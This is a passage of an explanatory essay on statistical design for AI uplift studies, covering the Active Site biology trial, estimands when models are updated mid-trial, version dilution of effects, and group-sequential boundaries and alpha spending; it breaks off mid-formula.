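# Sequential and adaptive trial designs for AI uplift studies when models are replaced quickly

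## Uplift studies, sequential trials and the pace of model releases

An AI uplift study is an experiment that measures how far access to an AI model changes what people can do. Researchers give some participants a model and withhold it from the rest, set everyone the same tasks and compare the results. The tasks may come from programming, law or customer service. In a large part of the field, they come from biology or computer security and serve as proxies for misuse, because developers and governments want to know whether a model could enable an untrained person to complete work that normally takes long training. Despite the name, some uplift studies find no gain, as Paskov, Wei and colleagues note in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

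Uplift studies are slow because participants have to learn, fail and try again, often over weeks, and researchers then need months to check and write up the results. Developers keep releasing models in the meantime. If a more capable model comes out before the results are published, the tested model is superseded, and the results may no longer be relevant to decision-makers.

Medical researchers have long had methods for looking at trial data early, stopping before the planned end, or changing a trial's design partway through. Statisticians developed these methods for treatments that stay the same. It is less clear whether they help when the treatment goes out of date, and the answer depends on details of how uplift studies work.

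### Arms, outcomes and the size of a trial

A trial divides its participants into arms, which are groups whose members all receive the same condition. An uplift study usually has a control arm with the internet only and a second arm with the internet plus a model. People differ in skill, patience and experience in ways that no questionnaire fully captures, and assigning them to arms at random keeps those differences from systematically favoring one arm. If the arms' results then differ by more than chance would explain, the model is the likely cause.

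Before the trial starts, the researchers name a primary outcome, the one measure they will base the main conclusion on. Otherwise, they could compare the arms on twenty measures and report whichever looked best.

Researchers choose two probabilities when they design the main comparison. Alpha is the allowed probability of declaring uplift when there is none, and is commonly set at 0.05. Power is the probability of detecting an uplift of a stated size if it exists, and researchers usually aim for 80% or 90%. A one-sided test puts all of alpha on one direction, so researchers can use it to conclude that the model helps but not that it hurts.

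When the outcome is success or failure, a standard approximation gives the number of participants that each arm needs:

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\left[\,p_C(1-p_C)+p_M(1-p_M)\,\right]}{(p_M-p_C)^2}$$

The researchers expect success rates of $p_C$ in the control arm and $p_M$ in the arm with a model. The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution and are 1.645 for a one-sided alpha of 0.05 and 1.282 for 90% power, where $\beta$ is the 10% chance of missing a real effect. The term in square brackets is the noise in the two success rates. The difference between the arms is squared in the denominator, so a trial designed to detect half the difference needs roughly four times as many people.

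Researchers have to guess all of these inputs, except alpha and power, before they have observed any participants.

### The Active Site trial

In the largest public trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory, the guesses turned out to be wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what frontier AI can do in synthetic biology, ran the trial.

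Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Together the tasks model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with low-risk materials in place of dangerous ones. Participants received objectives and equipment but no protocols or coaching. The primary outcome was success at all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production).

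All participants took the same four-hour course in using language models. An independent statistician then randomised them in a single batch, 76 to the internet-only arm and 77 to the arm with models. The assessors did not know which arm each sample came from. Participants in the arm with models could use any frontier model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI and switch between them freely. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that would block some biological questions.

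The treatment was therefore access to a changing set of models. On the first day, the set included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Participants received GPT-5 on 7 August, with a little over two weeks left, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end.

Hong and colleagues chose their sample size using simulations based on pilot work. They expected 18.8% of the internet-only arm and 40.4% of the arm with models to complete the core tasks. With those rates, the formula above gives 73 people per arm, and a common variant that pools the two rates gives 75. The team adopted 75 per arm for 90% power at a one-sided alpha of 0.05, and aimed to enrol 160 people to allow for dropouts.

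Five of 76 people completed the core tasks with the internet only (6.6%), and 4 of 77 did so with models (5.2%). The table compares Hong and colleagues' planning assumptions with the actual results.

| Outcome | Internet only, assumed | With models, assumed | Internet only, observed | With models, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
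| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three core tasks | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In the control arm, the success rate for cell culture was close to the planned rate. The other two tasks were far harder than the pilot work had suggested, and since a participant had to succeed at all three, the completion rate was far below plan in both arms. Only nine of the 153 participants completed all three tasks, so one or two chance successes could have changed which arm had the higher rate.

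The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are thus compatible with models that cut the completion rate to about a quarter and with models that more than doubled it, so they don't prove that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues estimated that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of completion. By the formula, a trial would have needed about 347 people per arm to detect a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

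In a companion survey, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) made a more cautious guess, expecting rates of 12% and 27%. By the same calculation, a trial planned around those rates would have had about 116 participants per arm. That is 50% more than the actual trial enrolled, but still far too few for the rates that occurred.

The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI models did better on four of the five tasks and succeeded in cell culture about six days earlier. They also got further through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. In a statistical analysis combining all five tasks, access to AI models multiplied success on a typical task by an estimated 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The team chose this analysis only after low completion rates had weakened the planned tests, so it deserves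 less weight than a positive primary outcome would have. It still suggests that a very large average effect is unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models.

Hong and colleagues dated their paper 18 February 2026, six months after the last session. The paper cites the system cards (safety documents that developers publish with a release) for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, but none of the participants had used either model. The team warns against treating the results as an estimate of worst-case risk from frontier models.

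### How long a model stays in front

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research institute Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single measure of model performance. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus displaced it in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times and the median leader has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's article on Epoch's 2026 analysis, *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*. OpenAI's o1 led for just over three months, the longest of any model since GPT-4.

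The laboratory phase of the Active Site trial alone ran for eight weeks, longer than the median time a model stays in the lead. The paper is dated 237 days after the first session, nearly five times that median.

However, the seven-week figure on its own exaggerates how fast a result becomes outdated, because the change at the top of an index can be very small. Epoch AI lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 points on its release at the end of March 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 142.6 to 147.3. OpenAI's o3 took the record sixteen days later with 147.1, which is inside that interval. A trial that had just started with Gemini would soon no longer have been testing the leading model, but its result might have been much the same with o3.

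The rate at which the leading score rises is a better guide. Epoch AI puts it at about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the score rises by just under two points in seven weeks, which is less than the uncertainty around a single model's score. Over the 237 days of the Active Site trial it rises by about nine points, nearly the gap between o1-mini, released in September 2024, and o3. Four or five successive changes of leader are a good reason to distrust a trial's result, but a single change is a weak reason.

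Even a nine-point difference on the index does not correspond to a fixed amount of uplift in laboratory work. The models in the trial already did well on written biology tests, and experts expected far more uplift than the participants showed. A later model could score many points higher and add little for a novice, or a modest improvement could remove the one obstacle that stopped most people. Molecular cloning may have been such an obstacle in 2025. The models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the internet-only arm, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. Hong and colleagues hypothesise that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer.

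### Why researchers cannot simply run the trial again

An uplift study needs new participants for each new model, because people who have spent eight weeks learning a task are no longer novices, whereas a benchmark of written questions takes little effort to repeat. This difficulty comes up in the interview study by Paskov and colleagues, the fullest account so far of what practitioners find hard about such trials.

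The interviewers approached 53 people who had run or were running uplift studies, and 16 agreed to talk, in July and August 2025. The team revised its paper in May 2026. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomised trials with at least two arms. Six concerned biology, and seven looked in some way at worst-case misuse. The studies ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, so the Active Site trial was larger than most. Three of the 16 will probably never be made public, for commercial or security reasons.

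Only one of the 16 people in the interview study worked at an AI company, although AI developers run uplift studies of their own. The study also shares two authors, Shen Zhou Hong and Xavier Roberts-Gaal, with the Active Site paper, so the two are not wholly independent sources on the field.

One expert told Paskov and colleagues that reviewers ask why researchers did not try some other model. "It's not a static benchmark that you can just re-run," the expert said; the team would have to recruit new participants. Another interviewee pointed out that if a trial were repeated six months later with a different model, people would also be more used to working with AI. If the second trial found more uplift, the researchers could not tell how much of the increase came from the model and how much from its users.

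In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, Active Site describes its result as a snapshot of mid-2025 and a baseline for later comparisons, and argues for running such studies regularly. That would require money and standing laboratory capacity, and new models could still be released during each round's eight weeks.

Nine challenges came up in the interviews. Paskov and colleagues consider only one of them specific to language models, with little precedent in older trials: the treatment can change during the study, sometimes without notice. The nine proposed solutions they collected include shared task libraries, guaranteed access to a fixed version of a model, and the use of phased product launches as natural experiments, but not stopping a trial early.

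The interview study's framework may explain part of this gap. It groups the challenges by the kind of validity they threaten, but leaves out the category for statistical inference because the interviewees' complaints were about what a study measures and how far its results generalise. Stopping rules belong to that category, so the omission is not evidence that practitioners have considered interim analyses and rejected them.

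### Sequential and adaptive designs

The Active Site paper describes a fixed design. Hong and colleagues mention no interim analysis or stopping rule, and they tested the primary outcome at the full alpha of 0.05.

In a sequential design, researchers analyse outcomes as they accumulate and stop if the evidence crosses a boundary set beforehand. Each planned analysis before the end of the trial is called an interim analysis. Setting the boundary in advance is essential because every extra test is another chance of a false positive. If there is no uplift, a researcher who tests at the 0.05 level every week and stops at the first significant result will still declare uplift far more often than one time in twenty.

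Sequential testing began in wartime industry in the 1940s, when Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, worked out how to inspect military supplies item by item and stop as soon as the results showed whether a batch was good enough. On average this took fewer inspections than a fixed sample. In the 1950s Peter Armitage and other medical statisticians adapted the method for clinical trials. Testing after every patient was awkward in trials spread over many hospitals, and by the end of the 1970s statisticians had developed the group-sequential design, which has a few planned interim analyses and a stopping boundary at each.

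The protocol of an adaptive design allows planned changes based on the accumulating data, such as enlarging the sample or removing an arm. A platform trial, the most flexible kind, continues indefinitely, and arms enter and leave while sharing a control arm. This makes it appealing for a field where a new leading model appears every few weeks.

That definition covers only planned changes, and the Active Site team made several that were unplanned. On the second day, they relaxed the condition for moving on from micropipetting because too few participants met it. After the last session, but before the investigators and analysts learned who had been in which arm, they lowered the success threshold for virus production to a level in line with what their own staff achieved. They also replaced the preregistered test with one better suited to small counts. These amendments were defensible responses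 to unforeseen events. An adaptive design's protocol would have stated in advance which results would trigger a change and what the change would be, so that the team could work out the effect on alpha before the trial began.

### Different reasons for stopping

The main reason to stop a clinical trial early is to protect the patients. Once there is convincing evidence that one treatment is better, every further patient in the other arm receives worse care for the sake of a more precise estimate. The case for stopping is even stronger if a treatment is doing harm. Many trials therefore have an independent committee that sees the interim results and can recommend stopping.

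Little of this applies to the people in an uplift study. A participant who struggles with cell culture because she has only a search engine is not injured, and at Active Site both arms received hourly pay. The main reasons to stop an uplift study early are timeliness and cost.

The trial scheduled 153 people for 156 hours each in a supervised laboratory, almost 24,000 participant-hours in total, and also required materials and staff. A rule that stopped a hopeless comparison halfway could have freed up to half of those hours for a trial of a newer model, or for one with an easier primary outcome.

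A developer that learns in July that a model gives novices substantial help can strengthen its safeguards while people are still using that model. If the finding arrives the following February, few people may still be using it. Extra precision also loses its value faster in uplift studies than in drug trials. A drug stays chemically the same, so a better estimate of its effect remains useful for as long as doctors prescribe it. An estimate for a particular AI model begins to lose its practical value with the next strong release, so researchers lose more by waiting for a narrower confidence interval.

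However, a precise estimate for an old model still has some value if Active Site is right that its trial should serve as a baseline for later ones, because any error in the baseline carries over into every comparison with it. Stopping a trial early makes that baseline less precise.

The Active Site trial's schedule also limits what a stopping rule could have achieved. All the participants began at the same time, so stopping early could have shortened the laboratory phase but not reduced the number recruited. That phase took eight of the 34 weeks between the first session and the paper. The other 26 weeks came after data collection had ended, so faster analysis and an early summary of the results would have saved more time than any interim look.

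## What a trial measures when its model changes

Every stopping rule relies on an estimate of uplift. If the model changes during the trial, that estimate might describe the original model, the mixture of models participants used, or the newer model that worries decision-makers by the time they read the results. Uplift can differ greatly among these, so researchers need to choose which one to estimate before they plan any early look at the data.

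### Three estimands

An estimand is the exact quantity a trial is designed to estimate. When models change quickly, an uplift study has at least three possible estimands. The snapshot effect is the uplift from one fixed version of a model, with the same settings and safeguards throughout. The current-access effect is the uplift from access to whichever model is current during the study, including updates and new releases. The decision-time effect is the uplift from the best model available on the day a developer or regulator acts on the results.

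Let $\Delta(m)$ be the uplift that model $m$ gives a particular group of people on a particular task. If the trial starts with model $m_0$, the snapshot effect is $\Delta(m_0)$. If each participant relies mainly on one model, and a share $w_m$ of them rely on model $m$, the current-access effect is the weighted average

$$\sum_m w_m\,\Delta(m).$$

The decision-time effect is $\Delta(m_D)$, where $m_D$ may not have existed when the trial ended.

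Recruiting more participants makes the estimate of $\Delta(m_0)$ more precise but does not reduce the gap between $\Delta(m_0)$ and $\Delta(m_D)$. Suppose the tested model adds 5 percentage points to the success rate and the newest model adds 20. A trial of the tested model with ten thousand participants would give a very precise estimate of about 5 points, and a regulator who took that as the current risk would underestimate it by 15 points.

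| Estimand | Question for a developer | Question for a regulator | What researchers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot effect | Is this version, with these safeguards, safe to release? | Does the evidence support the developer's claims about this version? | The same version throughout the trial |
| Current-access effect | How much did our users gain over this period? | How much were the available models helping people over this period? | A record of what was available and when |
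| Decision-time effect | Does our newest model need stronger safeguards? | How much could the best model help someone today? | An argument that links the tested model to the newest one |

Users' skill with AI also changes. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse two questions: how well people can use AI for a task now, and how well they would do a few years after a model's launch, once they had become much better at using AI. A developer deciding whether to release a model usually needs to answer the second, even if the model never changes. An estimand therefore has to specify the users as well as the model.

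A trial also has to specify what the model is compared with. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues blocked the AI summaries that search engines show above their results, so the control arm used the internet without AI. This makes the comparison clear, but fewer people will work under those conditions as AI spreads into ordinary software.

### Model updates as intercurrent events

The standard text on estimands is a medical one, *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). It is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) edition of an addendum endorsed in November 2019 by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common guidance. The addendum addresses the concern that people will misunderstand a treatment effect unless researchers spell out which effect they mean. Researchers should therefore define the estimand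 first, then choose a method of analysis that fits it, and then check how much the result depends on that method's assumptions.

An estimand has five parts, which *Current developments of the estimand concept* sets out. For the Active Site trial, the first four would be:

- the treatment and its alternative (models plus the internet, against the internet only)
- the population (people with minimal laboratory experience)
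- the variable (success or failure at the three core tasks)
- the summary that compares the arms (the ratio of completion rates)

The fifth part, a strategy for handling intercurrent events, was the addendum's main innovation. Intercurrent events are events after the start of treatment that change what a measurement means or prevent it from existing. For example, two patients may report the same level of pain, but if one of them has also taken another painkiller, researchers learn less from her score about the drug on trial. The FDA guidance doesn't treat such events as flaws in a trial, because they also happen in ordinary medical practice. It distinguishes them from missing data, such as outcomes that researchers never learn because a patient left the study.

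A model update fits this definition. Someone who succeeds at molecular cloning after an update still has a result, but it no longer reflects the original model alone. The addendum concerns medicines, and the analogy to model updates is imperfect. A patient often takes extra medication because the treatment is failing, whereas a developer's release date doesn't depend on how any participant is doing. A participant's decision to switch to the new release is closer to the medical case, because people who are stuck have more reason to try something else.

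The addendum offers five strategies. *A narrative review of estimands in drug development and regulatory evaluation* illustrates three of them with a trial of pain treatment in which some patients take extra painkillers against the rules. Under a treatment-policy strategy, researchers use those patients' pain scores as recorded. Under a hypothetical strategy, they estimate what the scores would have been without the extra painkillers. Under a composite strategy, they make the extra painkiller use part of the outcome, for instance by giving those patients the worst possible score.

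In an uplift study, a treatment-policy strategy gives the current-access effect, because researchers count every success, whichever version helped. A hypothetical strategy gives the snapshot effect. If the provider keeps the old version running, researchers can observe that effect directly. If not, they have to set aside everything that happened after the update and model what would have happened without it, which is hard when most successes come late in a trial. A composite strategy makes little sense here, because it would count participants as having failed just because the developer released a new version.

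The two other strategies have narrower uses. A while-on-treatment strategy uses results only up to the event, and could work for an outcome such as the number of steps each person had completed by the date of the update. A principal-stratum strategy restricts the question to people who would respond to the event in a certain way, such as those who would switch to a new model if offered it. Researchers cannot tell which control participants belong to that group, because nobody offers those participants the model.

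According to *The estimands framework*, a primer on the addendum, researchers should choose a strategy for each type of event rather than one for the whole study, and a treatment-policy strategy can suit an event that would also occur in routine practice. By that test, the strategy suits a study of people who subscribe to a hosted chatbot, since they receive updates whether they want them or not, but not a study of people who have downloaded an open-weight model, because their copy stays the same.

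The choice of estimand can change whether a result is significant, even without a model update. Among all 153 people in the Active Site trial, the cell-culture rates were 69% with models and 55% without, just short of significance (one-sided p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also analysed the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 64 in each arm, and found rates of 80% and 63% (p = 0.025). The first analysis estimates the effect of giving people access to models. The second is meant to estimate the effect on people who complete the program, but it loses some of the protection of randomisation because having a model may have influenced who kept coming.

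### Updates that reach everyone and updates that don't

Paskov and colleagues distinguish updates that reach all participants using a model from updates that reach only some of them. If a developer deploys an update everywhere at once, everyone in the arm with a model gets the same change. The comparison with the control arm can still be valid, but the trial then measures the effect of a changing system over a particular period. If participants use different versions at the same time, there is no longer a single treatment. Paskov and colleagues count this as a threat to internal validity, the trial's ability to show what caused the difference between its arms.

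Even if the model changes during a trial, random assignment keeps the arms comparable, so the difference between them still estimates the average effect of being in the arm with models. But this average depends on a mix of versions that nobody chose and that no later study could reproduce.

Comparing people within the arm carries a greater risk. If the new version reaches the most active users first, they might have done better anyway, so comparing the two versions would partly measure differences between their users.

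Even an update given to everyone can affect participants unevenly if they started on different dates. At Active Site everyone began together, so each new release reached them at the same stage. In a trial that enrols people over six months, a single update would reach some participants on their first day and others on their last. Control participants who enrolled on the same dates would keep the overall comparison fair, but the treatment would differ among participants.

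A new release can also affect the control arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper that proposes standards for uplift studies, gives the example of control participants who start using public AI tools after a major release. This would shrink the difference between the arms even though the model was just as useful. Active Site blocked language models on the devices and network it provided, but 4 of the 76 people in its control arm still reported occasionally using AI tools. Excluding them did not change the trial's conclusions.

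Researchers may not know that a model has changed. One expert in the interview study described planning an experiment around public models that could run code and install Python tools. Later the team began to see "a lot more refusals from the same exact model". The expert concluded that the provider had updated the model, and the team no longer had access to the earlier version. The expert said that a team unaware of such an update during a three-month study would be treating results as comparable when they weren't.

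This is one person's account, and it includes no measured refusal rate. The model itself may not have changed, because a provider can instead change a safety filter or the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message). Either kind of change would affect the trial in much the same way. The example also shows that a later version can be less useful to participants than an earlier one, so researchers cannot assume that an unannounced change will raise measured uplift.

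### How a mixture of models dilutes uplift

Suppose 20% of people succeed at a task with only the internet. An older model has no effect, and a newer model raises the success rate by 20 percentage points, to 40%. If half the people in the model arm use the older model and half use the newer one, the arm's success rate is 30%. The trial then measures an uplift of 10 points, which is not the effect of either model.

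The smaller difference is also much harder to detect. With 90% power and a one-sided alpha of 0.05, the sample-size formula from the previous section gives 86 people per arm for a 20-point uplift and 317 for a 10-point uplift. Halving the uplift therefore requires about 3.7 times as many people, slightly below the usual factor of four because the outcome variance falls too.

If only a share $w$ of the arm uses the model that works, the required sample grows by a factor of roughly $1/w^2$. The table applies this formula to several shares. Its last column gives the power of a trial that recruited 86 people per arm because its designers expected everyone to use the newer model.

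| Share using the newer model | Average uplift | People needed per arm | Power with 86 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 points | 86 | 90% |
| 75% | 15 points | 148 | 72% |
| 50% | 10 points | 317 | 45% |
| 25% | 5 points | 1,191 | 20% |

With an even mix of the two models, the trial would miss the uplift more than half the time. Its designers might conclude that AI models don't help, even though one of the models doubles the success rate.

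This arithmetic assumes that each person uses one model throughout, so it doesn't apply to a trial in which everyone switches from the older model to the newer one halfway through. If the task takes six weeks of steady work, a better model that arrives in week five may come too late to help anyone. If most people are stuck on a single step near the end, the same model might produce nearly the full 20 points. To work out the dilution, researchers therefore need to know both when the model changed and when in the task a model makes a difference.

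### Fixed versions and version records

The simplest way to avoid a mixture is to keep the model fixed. Experts proposed to Paskov and colleagues that versions be guaranteed for the length of a study, with explicit identifiers for the model and the configuration of the system around it. Researchers could use this version in a secure environment, so the provider wouldn't have to release a sensitive model publicly. These arrangements all depend on the provider's cooperation.

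Without a guarantee, researchers can still recover some of the lost information if they have a record of who used which version. In the trial with 86 people per arm and a half-and-half mixture, if the provider had given the newer model to a random half of the AI arm, and the researchers knew which half, they could compare those 43 people with all 86 controls. They would then be trying to detect the full 20-point effect, and their power would rise from 45% to about 75%. They would have to plan this comparison in advance, and it would not be valid if participants had picked their own models, because stronger participants might have favored one of them.

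Besides the version name, a useful log would include the system prompt, the tools the model could use and the safety filters in force, with a date for each. The version name alone is not enough, as in the refusal example, where the team believed it was still using the same model. Researchers could also submit the same harmless test prompts every morning and check whether the answers or the refusal rate had changed.

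Current guidelines only partly address model changes during a trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends pinning model versions and lists "model version drift", in which a provider silently updates a model during a study, as a threat to validity. Yet none of its 33 guidelines is devoted to model versions. Guideline 22 calls for version control of data, code and study materials, including prompts. Guideline 29 calls for sensitivity analyses that cover changes to the AI system during the study, which researchers can run only if they know that a change occurred. Guideline 32 recommends live monitoring of data quality, with preset thresholds for reviewing, pausing or halting data collection. The quantities to monitor include participants' exposure to the treatment but not the model version, so a team could follow all three guidelines and still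 miss a silent update.

The paper describes evaluating rapidly changing systems as a persistent problem, and nobody has tested whether following its framework improves research. Its template for stating results is still useful. It includes the population, the form of AI access, the comparison and the study period, along with a statement that any wider claim needs further evidence. A team that filled it in honestly would find it hard to present a current-access effect as the effect of a single model.

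Medical AI has had a reporting standard for longer. CONSORT-AI, which *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* introduced in 2020, adds 14 items to the usual checklist for trial reports, including the algorithm's version. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, a review of 65 trials published since then, found that median reporting of the version was only 20%, although the trials followed most of the standard well. If medical researchers often omit the version of a relatively stable algorithm, uplift researchers are unlikely to record frequent changes reliably unless they plan to do so from the start.

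*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers state the exact model version they tested and the safety mitigations active during the test. The standard is for benchmarks rather than uplift studies, but the reason for it applies to both. A model tested only with its safeguards on can look less dangerous, and users may later find ways around those safeguards.

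### Is a frozen snapshot out of date?

One objection to freezing the model is that nobody will care about the frozen version by the time the results come out. If the decision concerns the newest model, the snapshot effect is indeed not the number the decision-maker wants.

Results from trials with rolling access also go out of date. The newest model in the Active Site trial, which used rolling access, was six months old when the paper appeared. A current-access effect is an average over the models used in the trial, so researchers cannot easily say which model produced it. This makes it harder to update than an effect measured on a snapshot, where they can run the old and new versions on the same written questions and see how they differ. That comparison is only rough, because written scores in the Active Site trial were a poor guide to uplift in the laboratory.

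A regulator can reasonably rely on an old finding of high uplift for longer than on an old finding of none. If an older model gave novices substantial uplift, a newer one probably gives at least as much, unless its safeguards are stricter or the alternatives available without the model have improved. A clear positive result can therefore serve as a rough lower bound for later models, but a null result doesn't limit how much uplift they could give.

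Some decisions concern a fixed version. A developer that runs a trial before release needs to know the effect of that version with its release safeguards in place. For an open-weight model, the snapshot effect stays relevant after newer models appear, because people can keep using their copies and, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, the decision to release the weights is often irreversible.

The objection is strongest for studies of everyday use. A school that wants to know whether a chatbot subscription helps its students will receive every update, so a trial with a frozen version would test a product the school cannot buy. The current-access effect is the better estimand for such studies, and the researchers should report which versions the students had and when. In misuse studies, a developer or regulator usually has to decide about a particular model, so the snapshot effect is the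 better choice for the primary outcome. If a newer model is important enough to test, researchers can give it a separate arm.

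## Repeated looks at the data and alpha spending

After researchers choose which uplift to estimate, they can decide how often to look at the data. A group-sequential design lets them look before the planned end of the trial without raising the overall false-positive rate (alpha), provided they require stronger evidence at each look than a single test would need.

### Why repeated tests inflate error

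At each look, the researchers calculate a z-statistic, which is the difference between the arms divided by its standard error (roughly, the size of difference that chance alone tends to produce). If the model has no effect, a trial with a single analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive, meaning a z above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the researchers test again after collecting more data, some trials that did not cross the threshold at the first look will cross it by chance at the second, so the overall chance of a false positive exceeds 5%.

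Until Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated it in 1969, statisticians did not know how likely repeated tests were to produce a false positive, a significant result when there is no real effect. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives their figures for equally spaced looks, each tested at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false positive is 14.2% with five looks, 37.4% with 100 and 53.0% with 1,000.

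A stricter threshold at every look keeps repeated testing from raising the false-positive rate. In a 1974 article, Klim McPherson showed that testing the data ten times at the 5% threshold raises the false-positive rate to nearly 20%, and that using a 1.07% threshold each time brings it back to 5%. He also wanted trial protocols to fix the number and timing of the looks, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

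### How one look relates to the next

If the five tests used separate data, the chance of at least one false positive would be 22.6%. The real figure is lower because each look includes all the data from earlier looks, so a trial with an unremarkable z at one look will probably have one at the next.

The size of the overlap depends on the information fraction, the share of the trial's planned statistical information that has accrued by a given look. In a trial with equal arms, this is close to the number of people with known outcomes divided by the number planned. Let $Z_j$ and $Z_k$ be the z-statistics at an earlier and a later look, with information fractions $t_j$ and $t_k$. Their correlation is

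$$\operatorname{Corr}(Z_j,Z_k)=\sqrt{t_j/t_k}.$$

The formula follows from writing the later statistic as a mixture of old and new data:

$$Z_k=\sqrt{\frac{t_j}{t_k}}\;Z_j+\sqrt{1-\frac{t_j}{t_k}}\;Z_{\text{new}}$$

Here $Z_{\text{new}}$ comes only from people whose results arrived between the two looks, so it is independent of $Z_j$. The correlation is therefore the weight on the old data. It is $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, between a look halfway through and the final look, and 0.89 between the fourth and fifth of five equally spaced looks.

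DeMets and Lan (1994) explain in *Interim Analysis* that in a reasonably large trial, the statistics jointly follow a multivariate normal distribution with these correlations. Each statistic has a mean of zero if there is no uplift, and a mean that grows with the square root of the information fraction if there is. A trial with 90% power at a one-sided alpha of 0.05 has an expected z of about 2.07 halfway through and 2.93 at the end.

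This distribution is all a statistician needs to work out the error rate of any set of thresholds. Take a one-sided trial that tests at 1.645 halfway through and again at the end. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, and in about 2% of trials both tests give one. The chance of at least one is therefore 5% + 5% − 2%, or about 8%. To bring it back to 5%, the researchers need critical values $c_1$ and $c_2$ that satisfy

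$$\Pr(Z_1\ge c_1)+\Pr(Z_1<c_1,\;Z_2\ge c_2)=\alpha.$$

Many pairs of values satisfy this equation. Lowering $c_1$ makes early stopping easier but requires a higher $c_2$. If $c_1$ is high, $c_2$ can stay close to the value it would have without an interim look.

### The Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries

Two standard solutions are Pocock's (1977), which uses the same critical value at every look, and O'Brien and Fleming's (1979), which uses a critical value that falls as the data accumulate. With $K$ equally spaced looks, the O'Brien-Fleming critical value at look $k$ is a constant multiplied by $\sqrt{K/k}$, so it starts very high and ends close to the value for a trial with one analysis.

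The table gives the critical values that Lan and DeMets (1983) calculated in *Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials* for five looks and a one-sided alpha of 0.05. The three lower rows use spending functions, the more flexible method that the same paper introduced.

| Boundary | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Look 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
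| O'Brien-Fleming | 3.92 | 2.77 | 2.26 | 1.96 | 1.75 |
| Pocock-type spending | 2.18 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 2.09 | 2.07 |
| O'Brien-Fleming-type spending | 4.23 | 2.89 | 2.30 | 1.96 | 1.74 |
| Linear spending | 2.33 | 2.22 | 2.12 | 2.03 | 1.96 |

For a two-sided test at 5%, the Pocock value is 2.41 throughout, and the O'Brien-Fleming values run from 4.56 down to 2.04.

A Pocock trial can stop on fairly ordinary evidence at the first look, but its final threshold is stricter. A final z of 1.9 would be significant in a trial with a single analysis and exceeds the final O'Brien-Fleming threshold of 1.75, but it falls well short of the Pocock threshold of 2.12. At the first look, however, an O'Brien-Fleming trial stops only if z reaches 3.92, a one-sided p-value of about 0.00004. Almost no plausible uplift would produce that result with a fifth of the data.

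A simpler rule, from Peto and colleagues, uses a very high critical value, such as 3.5, at every interim look and the ordinary critical value at the end. The interim looks use so little alpha that the total hardly changes.

DeMets and Lan give two reasons why trialists came to prefer the O'Brien-Fleming boundary. It needs almost no extra participants, and it guards against early results that come from few events or unrepresentative patients. Both reasons apply to uplift studies, where the first people to enrol may be the most enthusiastic about AI. But O'Brien-Fleming also suits treatments whose long-term effect matters, and a model that will be replaced in weeks won't be used long enough to have one. The Pocock boundary makes more sense the faster a result loses its value.

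### Alpha spending functions

Both of these boundaries require researchers to fix the number of looks in advance and space them evenly. This proved awkward in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which randomised 3,837 heart attack survivors to the drug propranolol or a placebo. An independent committee planned to meet seven times and use O'Brien-Fleming boundaries. At the sixth analysis the test statistic was 2.82, above the critical value of 2.23, and after a long discussion the committee stopped the trial almost a year early.

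Critics later pointed out that the trial had not met the method's assumptions exactly, because the committee had met on calendar dates and the number of deaths between meetings varied. People also asked what would have happened if the committee had added a meeting between the fifth and sixth. The boundaries did not cover that look because nobody had planned for it.

Lan and DeMets's solution was to fix the rate at which a trial uses up its alpha, rather than the looks themselves. An alpha spending function $\alpha(t)$ gives the total alpha that the trial may have used by information fraction $t$. It starts at zero, never decreases and reaches the full alpha at $t=1$. They described three for a one-sided test:

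$$\alpha_{OF}(t)=2-2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\sqrt t}\right)$$

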